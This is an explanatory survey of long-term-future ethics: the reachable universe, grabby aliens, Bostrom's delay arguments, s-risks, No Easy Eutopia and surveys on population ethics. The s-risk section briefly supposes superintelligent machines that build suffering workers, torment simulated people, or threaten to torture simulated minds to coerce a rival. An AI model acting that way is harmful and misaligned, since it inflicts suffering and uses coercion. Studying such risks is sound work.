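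The figure of 16.5 billion light years is based on dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, staying constant. If the acceleration stopped, there would be no fixed limit on how many galaxies travellers could reach. If dark energy grew stronger, it could eventually tear apart planets and even atoms. Ord wrote that measurements supported a constant value to within about 10 per cent but had not excluded the alternatives. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) gives the same boundary as Ord, at a redshift of about 1.8, where light from galaxies reaches us stretched to 2.8 times its original wavelength.

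### Other civilisations

Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that civilisations in about 2.6 million galaxies could have reached Earth if they had set out two billion years ago at half light speed. If intergalactic travel is as easy as they suggest, it is puzzling that nobody has arrived. Either such civilisations are very rare, or they are hard to see, or travel is harder than it looks. The lack of any sign of them is therefore some evidence against the feasibility of spreading between galaxies, though it is equally compatible with humanity being alone.

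*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) starts from the puzzle of why humanity appeared so early. Evolution probably had to complete several very unlikely steps to produce a technological species. If there are n such steps, the chance of completing them all is proportional to the available time raised to the power n. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance. Some stars will burn for trillions of years, so on most assumptions more than 99 per cent of advanced life should appear later than humanity did.

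One hypothesis is that no civilisation will arise independently late in the universe's history, because "grabby" civilisations will already have taken the space. A grabby civilisation expands quickly, visibly changes the region it controls, prevents new civilisations from arising there, and stops only when it meets another.

The model has three parameters. Hanson and colleagues estimate the number of hard steps from the history of life on Earth, with six as a middle value. They estimate how often grabby civilisations appear by assuming that the date when humanity appeared is typical. They infer that these civilisations expand fast because we see none in the sky. Slow expanders would look large from Earth by now, while very fast ones would arrive soon after their light, so few observers would see them before they arrived.

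On these estimates, grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe. Humanity's descendants could meet one 200 million to 2 billion years from now, and each civilisation would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. The upper figure is about one 700th of the 20 billion galaxies in Ord's calculation, but even 100,000 galaxies would contain hundreds of times as many stars as Bostrom counted.

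Rivals also increase the loss from delay, because they keep expanding while humanity waits. Suppose humanity and a neighbour on every side would expand at the same speed and meet after 200 million years. Ignoring the expansion of space, humanity would lose 1 per cent of its eventual volume by starting about 1.3 million years late. If the meeting were 2 billion years away, the same loss would take a delay of 13 million years. Bostrom's conclusion still holds, since the loss from a delay of decades would still be trivial.

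The model relies heavily on one example, humanity, and on the assumption that grabby civilisations are visible. A preprint, *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), challenges that assumption, arguing that the empty sky is evidence against conspicuous civilisations that use the energy of whole galaxies but is compatible with machines that expand quietly. Ord describes one way to do this, in which settlers postpone any activity visible from afar until its light can no longer warn anyone outside their final territory. Hanson and colleagues also allow for subtler signs, in which case they predict that astronomers would find long circular arcs at the edges of alien regions. Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, finds that almost any plausible detection would mean a limit on how far humanity could expand.

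### What the calculations assume

The table separates what physics and astronomy support from what the calculations add.

| Calculation | Known physics and astronomy | Engineering guesses | Claims about minds and other life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom: lives lost | Rough number of stars; stars burn for a very long time | Habitats for ten billion people, or a vast computer, at each star | Simulations have experiences; 10¹⁷ operations a second match a brain |
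| Armstrong and Sandberg: probes | Output of the Sun; energy needed for a given speed; rough density of dust | A 30-gram self-copying machine; dismantling Mercury; rockets that work after billions of years | Machines can be intelligent enough; somebody wants to send them |
| Ord: reachable universe | Speed of light; measured expansion, if dark energy is constant | Craft that approach light speed, if anyone is to reach the limit | None needed for the limit itself |
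| Hanson and colleagues: rivals | Dates in Earth's history; no obvious aliens in the sky | Fast expansion that visibly changes whole regions | Life must pass several hard steps; some species expand until something stops them |

Ord's limit is the most secure of these results, but it is only an upper bound on how far anyone could travel. Bostrom's estimate of 10³⁸ lives is the least secure, because it depends on the engineering working and the simulations being conscious.

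### From numbers to duties

On the total view, a life in a distant galaxy counts as much as one on Earth. Bostrom concludes that utilitarians who accept this view should make reducing existential risk their first, second, third and fourth priorities. He adds that people who value friendship, character or beauty as well as pleasure can reach a similar conclusion, if they do not value a life less because many others exist or because it comes later. The argument also assumes that most of the lives would be good, which Bostrom considers a modest assumption.

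He thinks the conclusion would still hold under some discounting of the future, but not under a constant annual rate. At 1 per cent a year, 10³⁸ lives that began 10,000 years from now would together count for less than one life today. Most utilitarians reject such discounting because it treats a person's suffering as less important just because she is born later.

Rival civilisations are a greater difficulty for the total view, on which it does not matter whose well-being fills a galaxy. If humanity died out and aliens settled the same region a few hundred million years later, the loss would be the difference between the well-being humans would have created there and the well-being the aliens did create. That loss could be large, or there could even be a gain if the aliens were happier. The loss would be far greater if nobody else ever settled the region. A total utilitarian therefore has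 to consider the evidence for aliens as well as the number of stars.

### The people alive now

On a person-affecting view, nobody loses anything if the 10³⁸ people never exist. Bostrom reasoned that, on this view, if nobody now alive will live long enough to benefit from settling space, extinction is bad mainly because it cuts short existing lives, by an average of perhaps 40 years each. He considered this loss comparable in seriousness to world poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing extinction would be very important but would not outweigh everything else.

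Bostrom then argued that it would be overconfident to give living people less than about a 1 per cent chance of surviving until then, since ageing might become curable. Those who did survive could gain billions of years of experience. Extra resources might add little to an already comfortable life, and he noted that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically happier than people of modest means. But if longer life and greater mental powers kept adding to well-being, even a small chance of them could be worth a great deal. The argument would then rest on very long lives instead of very large populations.

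This makes speed much more important. Suppose a new technology would end the world's deaths, about 60 million a year, as soon as it arrived, and delaying it would reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point. That reduction would save, on average, 80 million of the 8 billion people alive, but more people than that would die during a delay longer than about sixteen months. On the total view, the same reduction would justify a delay of over 10 million years.

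In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) applies this reasoning to machines far more intelligent than people. He compares building them to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. For example, if a woman expects to live 40 more years without the technology and 1,000 with it, the gamble increases her expected lifespan as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 96 per cent. Under many of his assumptions, the best strategy is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

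Haggstrom says in *Full speed ahead* that such a narrow focus on the living is very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose earlier work helped establish the case for giving weight to the far future. Bostrom had already explained in 2003 how the two views diverge. In the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he emphasises that important factors outside the paper would also affect which date was best overall.

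One such factor is what living people want besides a longer life. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* objects that living people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. The woman in the example might refuse a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of killing her and her children, even if it raised everyone's expected lifespan. Her refusal would fit a person-affecting view, because she and her children already exist.

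### Tiny chances of vast value

Bostrom's claim about the 1 per cent chance relies on expected value, which is value multiplied by probability, as in the cryonics wager. The method works well for insurance, but it gives strange results when the outcome can be as large as 10³⁸ lives. Suppose a project had one chance in 10²⁰ of making that future possible. Its expected value would be 10¹⁸ lives, so the method would rank it above the certain rescue of everyone now alive. Philosophers call the willingness to accept such trades "fanaticism".

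Nobody can tell a chance of one in 10²⁰ from one in 10²⁵, although the difference changes the answer by a factor of 100,000. The project may also be just as likely to prevent the good future as to bring it about. When the estimates are this poor, the result of the multiplication depends mostly on which numbers somebody chose.

One remedy is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, but a driver who ignored a one-in-a-million risk on each journey would never fasten her seat belt, even if she drove every day for fifty years. Another is to cap how good an outcome can be, but this gives up the total view, because extra happy lives beyond a certain population would add almost nothing. Both remedies have drawbacks, but a theory that permits letting everyone die for the sake of an unmeasurable chance also has a serious problem.

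The objection matters when someone compares reducing extinction risk with helping people now, but it does not affect Bostrom's comparison of delay with risk, where the vast number cancels out. If a billion dollars reduced extinction risk by one part in 10,000, it would save 800,000 living people on average, at $1,250 each. That is cheaper than the rough figure of $5,000 for saving a child from malaria, so the spending could be justified without counting future lives. If the same money reduced the risk by only one part in 100,000, the cost would be $12,500 for each living person, and malaria prevention would be the better choice unless future lives counted too.

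## Estimates of how good or bad an expanded future would be

Bostrom's argument for settling space assumes that most of the people there will have good lives. If most of them were miserable, settling more galaxies would make the outcome worse, and the enormous number of people would be a reason against expansion.

### A 70 per cent chance of more suffering

In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011, last revised 2019), Brian Tomasik gave a probability of about 70 per cent that humans or their successors will cause more suffering than they prevent if they colonise space. The figure is a judgement, not a calculation, based on weighing the ways settlers might add to suffering or relieve it.

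Tomasik's estimate counts only total suffering. A galaxy of a trillion happy people who occasionally had toothache would contain more suffering than an empty one, so it would fall within the 70 per cent. Someone who accepts the total view could therefore agree with the estimate and still want to settle the galaxy. The other 30 per cent covers futures in which settlers relieve more suffering than they create. Tomasik also leaves out possible bargains in which people who want less suffering support settlement in return for safeguards.

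Tomasik doubts that humane people would be in charge. A colony that gave up leisure and friendship to build ships faster might displace one that did not. A single world authority could prevent this competition, but it might not have humane values either. Some people expect very intelligent machines to discover what is right and do it. Tomasik replies that many brilliant people know how farm animals suffer and eat meat anyway.

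### Wildlife, simulations and programs that might feel pain

Humane settlers could still spread suffering unintentionally. They might make other planets habitable and stock them with animals, or send capsules of simple organisms to seed life across the galaxy, which some enthusiasts consider a duty. In many species most young die soon after birth, so a new biosphere could contain a great deal of pain. Tomasik considers the capsules the bigger long-term problem, because making a planet habitable would take at least thousands of years and he expects digital minds, which do not need habitable planets, to arrive much sooner.

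Those minds could suffer too. A scientist who wanted to know how often intelligence evolves might simulate the history of life on a million planets. If the simulated animals could feel, she would create a million worlds in which animals starve and eat one another. Rival AI systems planning a war might simulate its battles in similar detail.

Some of the suffering might occur in programs that nobody thinks of as minds. Many AI systems learn by reinforcement, receiving a numerical reward when they do well and a penalty when they do badly. An advanced system might run huge numbers of small components that learn this way, and Tomasik suggests that some could resemble the brain's pain processes closely enough to suffer. He calls them suffering subroutines. The engineers who used them would not intend any harm and might never learn that they had caused it.

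His most general argument is about energy. Earth intercepts about one part in 2 billion of the Sun's output, so the swarm in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, which captures a third, would have roughly 700 million times as much energy. If settlers spent it on running minds, total suffering would rise unless each unit of energy produced hundreds of millions of times less suffering than it does on Earth. The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion holds only if the new minds would suffer. If they lived on Pearce's gradients of bliss, their total suffering would be zero however many there were.

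### Suffering on an astronomical scale

In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) define a suffering risk, or s-risk, as a risk of severe suffering on a scale vastly exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. They argue that s-risks are about as severe and probable as extinction risks.

The total amount of suffering could be astronomical even if most people did not suffer. Bostrom's cautious estimate allows for 10²³ lives a century. If one in a million were a life of torment, there would be 10¹⁷ such lives a century, almost a million times the number of humans who have ever lived. In a worse case, people whose lives are mostly suffering would outnumber those whose lives are mostly happy, either for a time or across the whole future. A classical utilitarian might accept an age of misery if it led to a much longer happy one, but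 would reject a future in which misery predominated overall. Someone who thinks that no amount of happiness can outweigh torture would reject even a future in which one life in a million was a life of torment.

Evolution produced pain, which suggests that pain may be a simple way to control behaviour. A superintelligent machine that built worker robots might use it for the same reason. Sotala and Gloor cite a psychological theory that negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as fleeing when afraid, while positive ones encourage play and exploration that build skills and friendships. Workers built to obey would have little use for play and exploration, so the machine might leave out happiness. This argument extends a theory about humans a long way. It also conflicts with Pearce's claim that a signal without unpleasantness could do everything pain does. If he is right, the machine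 could get the same work from robots that felt nothing.

The machine could cause suffering without being hostile. Its designers might have trained it to consider only humans, or failed to give it any goal of avoiding suffering. It might even aim to create as much happiness as possible and use suffering robots because they were the quickest way to start settling space.

A machine could harm simulated people, which Bostrom calls mind crime. To study human psychology, it might create conscious copies of people, put them in painful situations and delete them afterwards. It might also threaten to torture simulated minds unless a rival gave in.

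People could also cause s-risks. Someone playing a computer game today may kill thousands of computer-controlled opponents. If future opponents could feel, a billion players would kill trillions of them. A society that believed in harsh punishment could keep criminals alive and suffering indefinitely. In an economy of emulated workers, competition might force employers to use anxious or unhappy emulations if those were the most productive. Hanson expects emulations to work most of the time and be generally happy, but Sotala and Gloor point out that this depends on happiness and productivity going together.

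These scenarios show several ways in which vast suffering could arise without much cruelty, but not how probable it is, so the claim that s-risks are about as probable as extinction is also a judgement. The probability depends largely on how simple a mind can be and still suffer. If very simple algorithms can suffer, an indifferent machine would probably create huge numbers of sufferers by accident. Such accidents would be rarer if suffering requires something more specific, such as a particular kind of self-awareness.

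### One attempt to add up the arguments

*The Future Might Not Be So Great* (Jacy, 2022) lists arguments on both sides and scores how strongly each bears on the value of human expansion. Those in favour include humanity's past progress, people's tendency to want good things more than bad ones, and the benefits of cooperation. Those against include humanity's record of harming people and animals, the use of suffering as a threat, and evolution's tendency to produce more pain than pleasure.

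Some facts are evidence for both sides. Nobody invented factory farming to make hens suffer, which suggests that people mostly mean well. But people know about the suffering and could stop it, which suggests that meaning well is not enough. The list also includes opposite answers to whether beings that can suffer will be able to protect themselves. A citizen can leave a job that makes her miserable, but a program copied a million times to sort photographs probably cannot.

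Jacy combined the scores in several ways. The total was highly negative about 30 per cent of the time, weakly negative 40 per cent, weakly positive 30 per cent and almost never highly positive. These percentages show how often different methods of adding up personal judgements gave each answer, not how likely a bad or good future is. Jacy advises readers to be very sceptical of all such estimates.

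The essay concludes that effort should move from preventing extinction towards improving the lives of future beings. A common reply is that humanity should survive first and decide later whether to expand. Jacy considers this circular, because it assumes that future people will choose well, which is the point in dispute. They also could not easily reverse a decision to expand once self-copying probes had left.

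### Reasons for more optimism

Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, concede that the option to decide later is worth little, because they expect most of the harm to come from futures run by indifferent or malicious agents, who would make worse decisions than people could make now. They still conclude that reducing the risk of extinction is good in expectation on most views that judge actions by their consequences, with estimates ranging from neutral to extremely positive.

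One of their reasons is that people have gradually extended moral concern from their own group to strangers and, to some extent, animals. Greater wealth could make it easier to act on that concern. Sotala and Gloor report Ben West's argument that people who cause suffering are usually "not evil, just lazy". For example, machines reduced the demand for forced labour, and meat grown from cells could make factory farms uneconomic. But better ships also made it possible to carry close to 12 million Africans into slavery, and meat consumption per person has been rising for more than fifty years. Technology seems to reduce cruelty when it makes the kinder option cheaper, and can increase it when it doesn't. A rich civilisation could afford the kinder option even when it was more expensive. It is much less certain that its concern would extend to strange digital minds, because past progress mostly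 benefited beings more like the people in power.

Another reason for optimism is that hardly anyone wants suffering for its own sake. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect future agents to value some of the things we value, or things we are neutral about, but not the very things we consider bad. For example, of 100 groups with equal resources, ten might try to create happy beings, one might try to create miserable ones, and 89 might build monuments. If happiness and misery take the same resources to produce, the groups would deliberately create ten times as much happiness as misery.

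This is a good argument against the fear that suffering will predominate. It is weaker against Tomasik's worries, because most of the suffering he describes would be a by-product of something else. For example, the 89 groups building monuments might use robots that feel pain. Threats are another exception, since a blackmailer might create suffering because other people hate it.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz also modelled a future in which today's humans, farmed animals and wild animals spread to other planets. The result is positive if they weight each creature by its number of neurons, and negative if they use the square root of that number. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a mouse's about 70 million, so one person counts for about 1,200 mice by the first method but only about 35 by the second. The choice of weights is a moral judgement, and they warn that changing their other assumptions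 could also reverse the result.

Settlers might also relieve suffering that already exists. Pearce has proposed "cosmic rescue missions" to help animals on other planets. Tomasik likes the idea but doubts that it would outweigh the harm from expansion. Nobody has found such animals, extraterrestrial life may mostly be bacteria or other life that cannot feel, and environmentalists might want people to leave it alone.

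A stronger reply is that humans might prevent worse settlers from taking their place. Tomasik tests this with invented numbers. Suppose that alien settlers would cause 1 unit of suffering and humane human settlers half a unit. Suppose also that there is an even chance that settlement from Earth would not be guided by humane values, in which case it would also cause 1 unit. Settlement from Earth would then cause an average of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 units. If humanity stays at home, the expected suffering is 1 unit multiplied by the chance that aliens arrive. Settling therefore causes less suffering only if that chance is above 75 per cent, and Tomasik found it hard to be so confident.

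The grabby-alien model of Hanson and colleagues implies a much higher chance that other civilisations would eventually settle the space if humanity did not. If that chance were close to 100 per cent, human settlement would cause less suffering than leaving the space to them (0.75 units against 1). Tomasik's conclusion could thus depend on how common aliens are, as well as on how humane people are.

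In any case, he does not recommend trying to stop settlement. He thinks somebody would probably go regardless, and that people who fought settlement would make their own cause unpopular. He would rather they cooperated with space enthusiasts and asked for safeguards, such as a promise not to spread wildlife.

### Why a good future might still fall short

Even if humanity survives and avoids vast suffering, it might end up with only a little of the value it could achieve. In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill ask how much of that value humanity would achieve if nobody made a serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best outcome. They score extinction at 0 and a best feasible future, roughly what humanity would reach in the luckiest one in 10,000 cases, at 1. They call a future that scores above 0.5 mostly great and one that scores above 0.9 a eutopia.

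A future scores 0.5 if getting it for certain would be as good as a coin toss between a best feasible future and extinction.

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even a future most readers would probably rate highly could have serious faults that its citizens never noticed. Their example is a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live freely and very happily, with minimal suffering among animals and digital minds. If people owned digital minds as they now own software, those minds might be far worse off than they could have been. If digital minds had the vote, they might soon outnumber human voters, which would be a disaster for anyone who thinks human values are especially important. A future full of blissful machines would delight someone who thinks only pleasure matters, but someone who also values friendship and knowledge might think it had lost almost everything of value.

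To show how such faults could add up, they suggest treating the value of the future as the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. Moderate failings in each factor then leave little value overall:

| Score on every factor | Value with five factors | Value with ten factors |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 70% | 17% | 3% |
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% |

One serious failure has a similar effect. If four factors are perfect and the fifth is at 10 per cent, only 10 per cent of the value remains. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to a life that goes well in every way except for severe chronic pain.

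In the version with five factors, each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the average value of their product is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. A future better than three quarters of the others is worth 0.034, and one better than 999 in 1,000 is worth about 0.48. If 0.48 is the best we can realistically hope for, a mostly great future needs at least half that, 0.24, and about 1.5 per cent of futures reach it. If the best feasible future is instead one better than 9,999 in 10,000, the share falls to about 0.6 per cent.

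These percentages follow from the model, but the choice of model is a judgement. Averaging the factors would give 80 per cent overall to a society that scored 80 per cent on each. The factors may also be connected, since a society wise enough to treat digital minds well might be wise about other things too. If a society always scored the same on all five, about 13 per cent of futures would be mostly great. The case for pessimism is therefore much stronger if success on one factor is only weakly related to success on the others.

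### Fussy and easygoing views

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view fussy if, on that view, only a narrow range of futures is near-best. Their rough test is whether less than 1 per cent of futures would be mostly great, on that view, without a deliberate effort to achieve the best. On an easygoing view, many different futures are nearly as good as possible.

The total view is fussy because it puts no upper limit on value, so twice as many equally happy people are twice as good. On Ord's figures, about 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. Even a society that filled every reachable galaxy might fall far short, because some ways of using energy and matter could produce far more value than others. In support of this, Moorhouse and MacAskill cite a survey in which more than half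 of respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

A bounded view, which limits how good an outcome can be, is easier to satisfy than an unbounded one only if the limit applies just to the difference that humanity makes. Once a hundred billion people were thriving, further growth would then add little. If the limit applies instead to the whole universe, which may contain countless other civilisations, humanity's contribution is so small that doubling it would still roughly double its value.

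The result depends on how the view counts suffering. Suppose it counts good and bad separately, with a similar limit on each, and that one happy solar system takes the good more than halfway to its limit. One miserable solar system would then take the bad more than halfway to its limit. A civilisation spread over 10²² stars could therefore fail to be mostly great because of misery around a single star.

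If the view subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit, it becomes easygoing, but with a strange implication. If a million galaxies of misery exactly cancelled out the happiness in other galaxies, adding one happy solar system would turn an outcome no better than extinction into a mostly great one. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that most plausible views are fussy, which seems right for views that put a number on every outcome. They set aside views on which some outcomes can't be compared.

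People who are unsure which view is right cannot just average them, because the result depends on how they put the views on a common scale. In one of the essay's examples, which uses illustrative scores, common-sense utopia scores 0.8 on each of two bounded views and 0.0001 on an unbounded one. With equal confidence in each, the average is about 0.53. The worst feasible future scores −1 on two of the views and −10,000 on the third, for an average of about −3,334. On this scale, a 10 per cent chance of that future would make almost any gamble unacceptable, but other reasonable ways of comparing the views make such a gamble look attractive.

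A narrow target can still be likely to be hit if people aim for it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. The low percentages apply to a world in which hardly anyone is aiming for the best future.

### Survival or improvement

If futures in which humanity survives usually fall far short of a best feasible future, improving them could be worth more than making survival more likely. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, illustrates this with an 80 per cent chance of surviving the century and a future after survival worth 10 per cent of a best feasible one. The expected value is 8 per cent (0.8 × 10). Eliminating the 20 per cent risk would raise it to 10 per cent. Raising the value of the future after survival from 10 to 12.5 per cent, with the risk unchanged, would have the same effect (0.8 × 12.5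 = 10).

The table compares solving each problem completely. The first three rows use MacAskill's inputs, and the last two use more optimistic ones.

| Chance of survival | Value of a surviving future | Gain from making survival certain | Gain from making a surviving future as good as possible | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90.25 points | 361 |
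| 99% | 1% | 0.01 points | 98.01 points | 9,801 |
| 80% | 50% | 10 points | 40 points | 4 |
| 80% | 90% | 18 points | 8 points | 0.4 |

Each ratio is calculated from two inputs, both of which are judgements. MacAskill describes the first row as close to his own views. Someone who expected the future, given survival, to achieve 90 per cent of its potential should put survival first.

The table shows the size of each problem but leaves out how easy each is to reduce. People know some ways to make a pandemic less likely, but a policy that would improve life in a million years is harder to name. MacAskill considers this the strongest objection to his position, so he claims only that the two kinds of work have roughly similar priority. He adds that far fewer people work on improving the futures in which humanity survives.

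### Futures worse than nothing

The factor model cannot represent futures worse than extinction, which are the outcomes that worry Tomasik. Every factor lies between 0 and 1, so their product can never fall below zero, the value the model gives to extinction. Allowing negative factors would not fix this, because the product of two negative numbers is positive, and a society that failed badly in two ways would count as a success.

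Including bad futures can change the comparison between survival and improvement. Suppose that a surviving future has a 90 per cent chance of being worth 20 and a 10 per cent chance of being worth −80. The average is 10, as in MacAskill's example. Halving the chance of the bad future would raise the average to 15, a larger gain than removing all the risk of extinction. If the chance of the bad future were 25 per cent, the average would be −5, and making survival more likely would make the expected outcome worse.

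MacAskill accepts that s-risks deserve serious attention and might be the top priority on some values, but he mostly sets them aside to focus on making good futures better. In a footnote to the collected *Better Futures* essays, he estimates that suffering should count for four to ten times as much as happiness. He still suspects that pursuing the best futures matters more than preventing the worst, partly because s-risks are hard to reduce, though he says he is far from certain.

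### Small fractions of an enormous value

A low score can also make a good future sound bleak. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that many of the futures they score poorly would be wonderful in absolute terms. Moorhouse has since said it would be a mistake to think of a world with a hundred-thousandth of the best possible value as barren or hollow, because its joy, freedom and discovery would be real.

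The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars. If ten billion happy people lived around each, there would be 10²¹ people. Even if none of them suffered involuntarily or died before they wanted to, their civilisation would achieve only about one 20-billionth of the highest possible value on the total view, because all the other galaxies within reach would be empty.

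## Surveys of the public and of experts

Tomasik and MacAskill disagree about priorities partly because they weigh happiness and suffering differently, and no one can settle by measurement which weighting is right. Surveys can show how many people share such judgements and how much their answers vary with the question.

### The experience machine

In 1974 the American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. A customer would float in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain and feel that she was writing a great novel or making a friend. In a passage quoted on a University of Notre Dame course page, he asked, "What else can matter to us, than how our lives feel from the inside?" Nozick expected people to refuse the machine, and took this to show that they care about contact with reality as well as pleasure. If they are right to care,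 a future of pure bliss could lack something important.

Most people surveyed say they would refuse to enter an experience machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that 84 per cent preferred reality in a 2014 study by the philosopher Dan Weijers, and 71 per cent in a 2018 study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven. Hindriks and Douven also asked whether people would take a pill that gave the same experiences, or another that improved their overall functioning. More people accepted the pills than the machine, so some of the resistance seems to be to the tank and the electrodes.

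People might also refuse because they have children to look after or dislike leaving the life they know. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested the second possibility by reversing the choice. He asked 72 American undergraduates to imagine learning that they were already in the machine. McConnell Center's *A response to experience machine* (2022) reproduces a version in which the operators apologise for connecting the wrong person. The student can stay, with no memory of the conversation, or go back to real life.

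De Brigard told a third of the students nothing about their real lives, and 54 per cent of them chose to leave the machine. Thirteen per cent of those told they were really in a maximum-security prison chose to leave, as did half of those told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. De Brigard attributes much of the resistance to entering the machine in Nozick's version to status quo bias, a preference for one's current situation. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025), he gives risk aversion as another possible cause.

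The experiment is good evidence that refusing Nozick's machine does not show a strong attachment to reality, because people with such an attachment would nearly all have left. Reality may still matter to people, though, since students who cared only about pleasure and familiarity had no reason to give up a pleasant life for one they knew nothing about, yet 13 out of 24 did. The groups were also very small, and with 24 students the true figure behind that 54 per cent could be from about 35 to 72 per cent.

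In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2014) tried to remove the status quo by asking people to choose for a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in the machine and half outside it. He concluded that the answers gave no strong evidence for or against the view that only experiences matter. *The experience machine and the expertise defense* notes that some people who refuse the machine for themselves would advise a stranger to enter it permanently, and presents evidence that professional philosophers are not immune to such biases.

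Pearce uses the same kind of reversal when he asks whether anyone would urge blissful aliens to bring back suffering. The experience machine studies support his suspicion that people defend what they already have. But refusing the machine is not a direct objection to his plan, because people living on gradients of bliss would still have real friends and write real novels.

### How much happiness outweighs suffering

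Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, ran nine online experiments with 5,776 participants. For the first, they recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and kept the answers of the 474 who passed attention checks. Some imagined a world of 1,000 people, each of whom constantly felt either as if they were falling in love or as if they were being tortured. They gave the percentage who would have to be happy for the world to be "overall positive". Their average answer was 76 per cent, or about three happy people for every miserable one. Others said what percentage of each person's life would have to be happy, and their average was 75 per cent.

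Perhaps they thought that torture feels worse than falling in love feels good. To test this, the researchers described mild feelings to 278 people and told them that the happiness and unhappiness were exactly equal in intensity, so that anyone who had an hour of each would consider the two hours neutral overall. The average share of happy people required in a population fell to 62 per cent, or about 1.6 happy people for every unhappy one. The most common answer was 51 per cent, which gives happiness and suffering equal weight, so the average combines the answers of people who treated the two alike and people who gave suffering extra weight.

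An experiment with 356 people casts doubt on whether the averages measure a weight. Its scale ran from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the greatest bliss.

| Happy people | Unhappy people | Average share who must be happy |
|---|---|---|
| Mildly happy | Extremely unhappy | 82% |
| Extremely happy | Extremely unhappy | 72% |
| Mildly happy | Mildly unhappy | 65% |
| Extremely happy | Mildly unhappy | 62% |

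Suppose extreme happiness is +100 and mild unhappiness is −10. If the two count equally, a world in which 10 per cent of people are happy is already positive (0.1 × 100 is more than 0.9 × 10). To justify requiring 62 per cent, suffering would have to count about 16 times as much as happiness. In the row where both are mild, the same reasoning gives a weight of less than 2. A simpler explanation is that many participants felt that most people in a good world should be happy, and did not add up the happiness and suffering. The results therefore neither support nor undermine MacAskill's estimate that suffering should count for four to ten times as much as happiness.

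People object much more to causing pain than to a world that contains it. Caviola and colleagues describe an earlier pilot study in which 14 people considered pressing a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and someone else ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure. All of them refused. When the researchers asked how many minutes of pleasure would change their minds, the lowest answer was 800. When they asked how many people would each have to receive a minute of pleasure, all but one said no number would be enough. Fourteen people are too few to establish much, but the contrast suggests that such answers reflect a rule against harming others as well as the badness of pain.

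*Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* applies the asymmetry that Caviola and colleagues found to the World Happiness Report, which collects people's ratings of their own lives, and calculates that the world's total well-being is negative. The calculation needs a figure for how much more suffering counts than happiness, and the experiments give very different figures depending on the wording. It also assumes that suffering is as bad as the average participant thinks, but most people can be wrong about a moral question, as they were in the many societies that once accepted slavery.

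### Whether extra people make a world better

On the total view, an additional happy person makes the world better. Many philosophers find it more natural to say that an additional miserable person makes the world worse but an additional happy person makes it neither better nor worse. Caviola and colleagues asked 157 Americans to imagine a world of a million people whose lives were exactly neutral, and to rate the effect of adding one more person on a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better). The average rating was 5.1 for an extremely happy person and 3.1 for an extremely unhappy one. Both averages are about equally far from the midpoint of 4, so participants did not share the philosophers' asymmetry between happy and miserable lives.

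A second experiment, with 369 people, varied how many people the world already contained. Adding a happy person scored 5.6 if the world was empty and 4.7 if it contained ten billion neutral people. On a strict total view the two additions are equally good, so participants agreed with that view that adding a happy person is an improvement, but not that the improvement is equally large in both worlds.

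An earlier study by the economist Dean Spears, which Caviola and colleagues summarise, used the more familiar case of a couple deciding whether to have another child. Nearly 75 per cent of participants thought it morally relevant if the child would be happy, and also if the child would suffer. Only 15 per cent thought suffering was relevant and happiness was not.

People stop preferring larger populations well before those populations would need to spread to another galaxy. Caviola and colleagues asked 789 people to choose between pairs of civilisations that would last for millions of years, with several Earth-like planets and plenty of resources. On a scale where 7 is a strong preference for the larger civilisation, participants who imagined happy people gave an average of 5.1 when choosing between 1,000 and 10,000 people. The average fell to 3.7, a slight preference for the smaller civilisation,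 when the choice was between one billion and ten billion. The median ideal size was 1.5 million people.

Some participants still worried about overcrowding, although the researchers had ruled it out, and the question didn't specify whether other humans existed elsewhere. The median ideal size for a civilisation of *unhappy* people was 100. Zero seems the obvious answer, so some people probably answered without much thought. In later experiments, participants even preferred to add suffering people to a miserable world if this raised average happiness. Prompting them to reflect strengthened their preference for the better total, which suggests that first reactions are a poor guide to what people would say after thinking about it.

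### What a future civilisation should strive for

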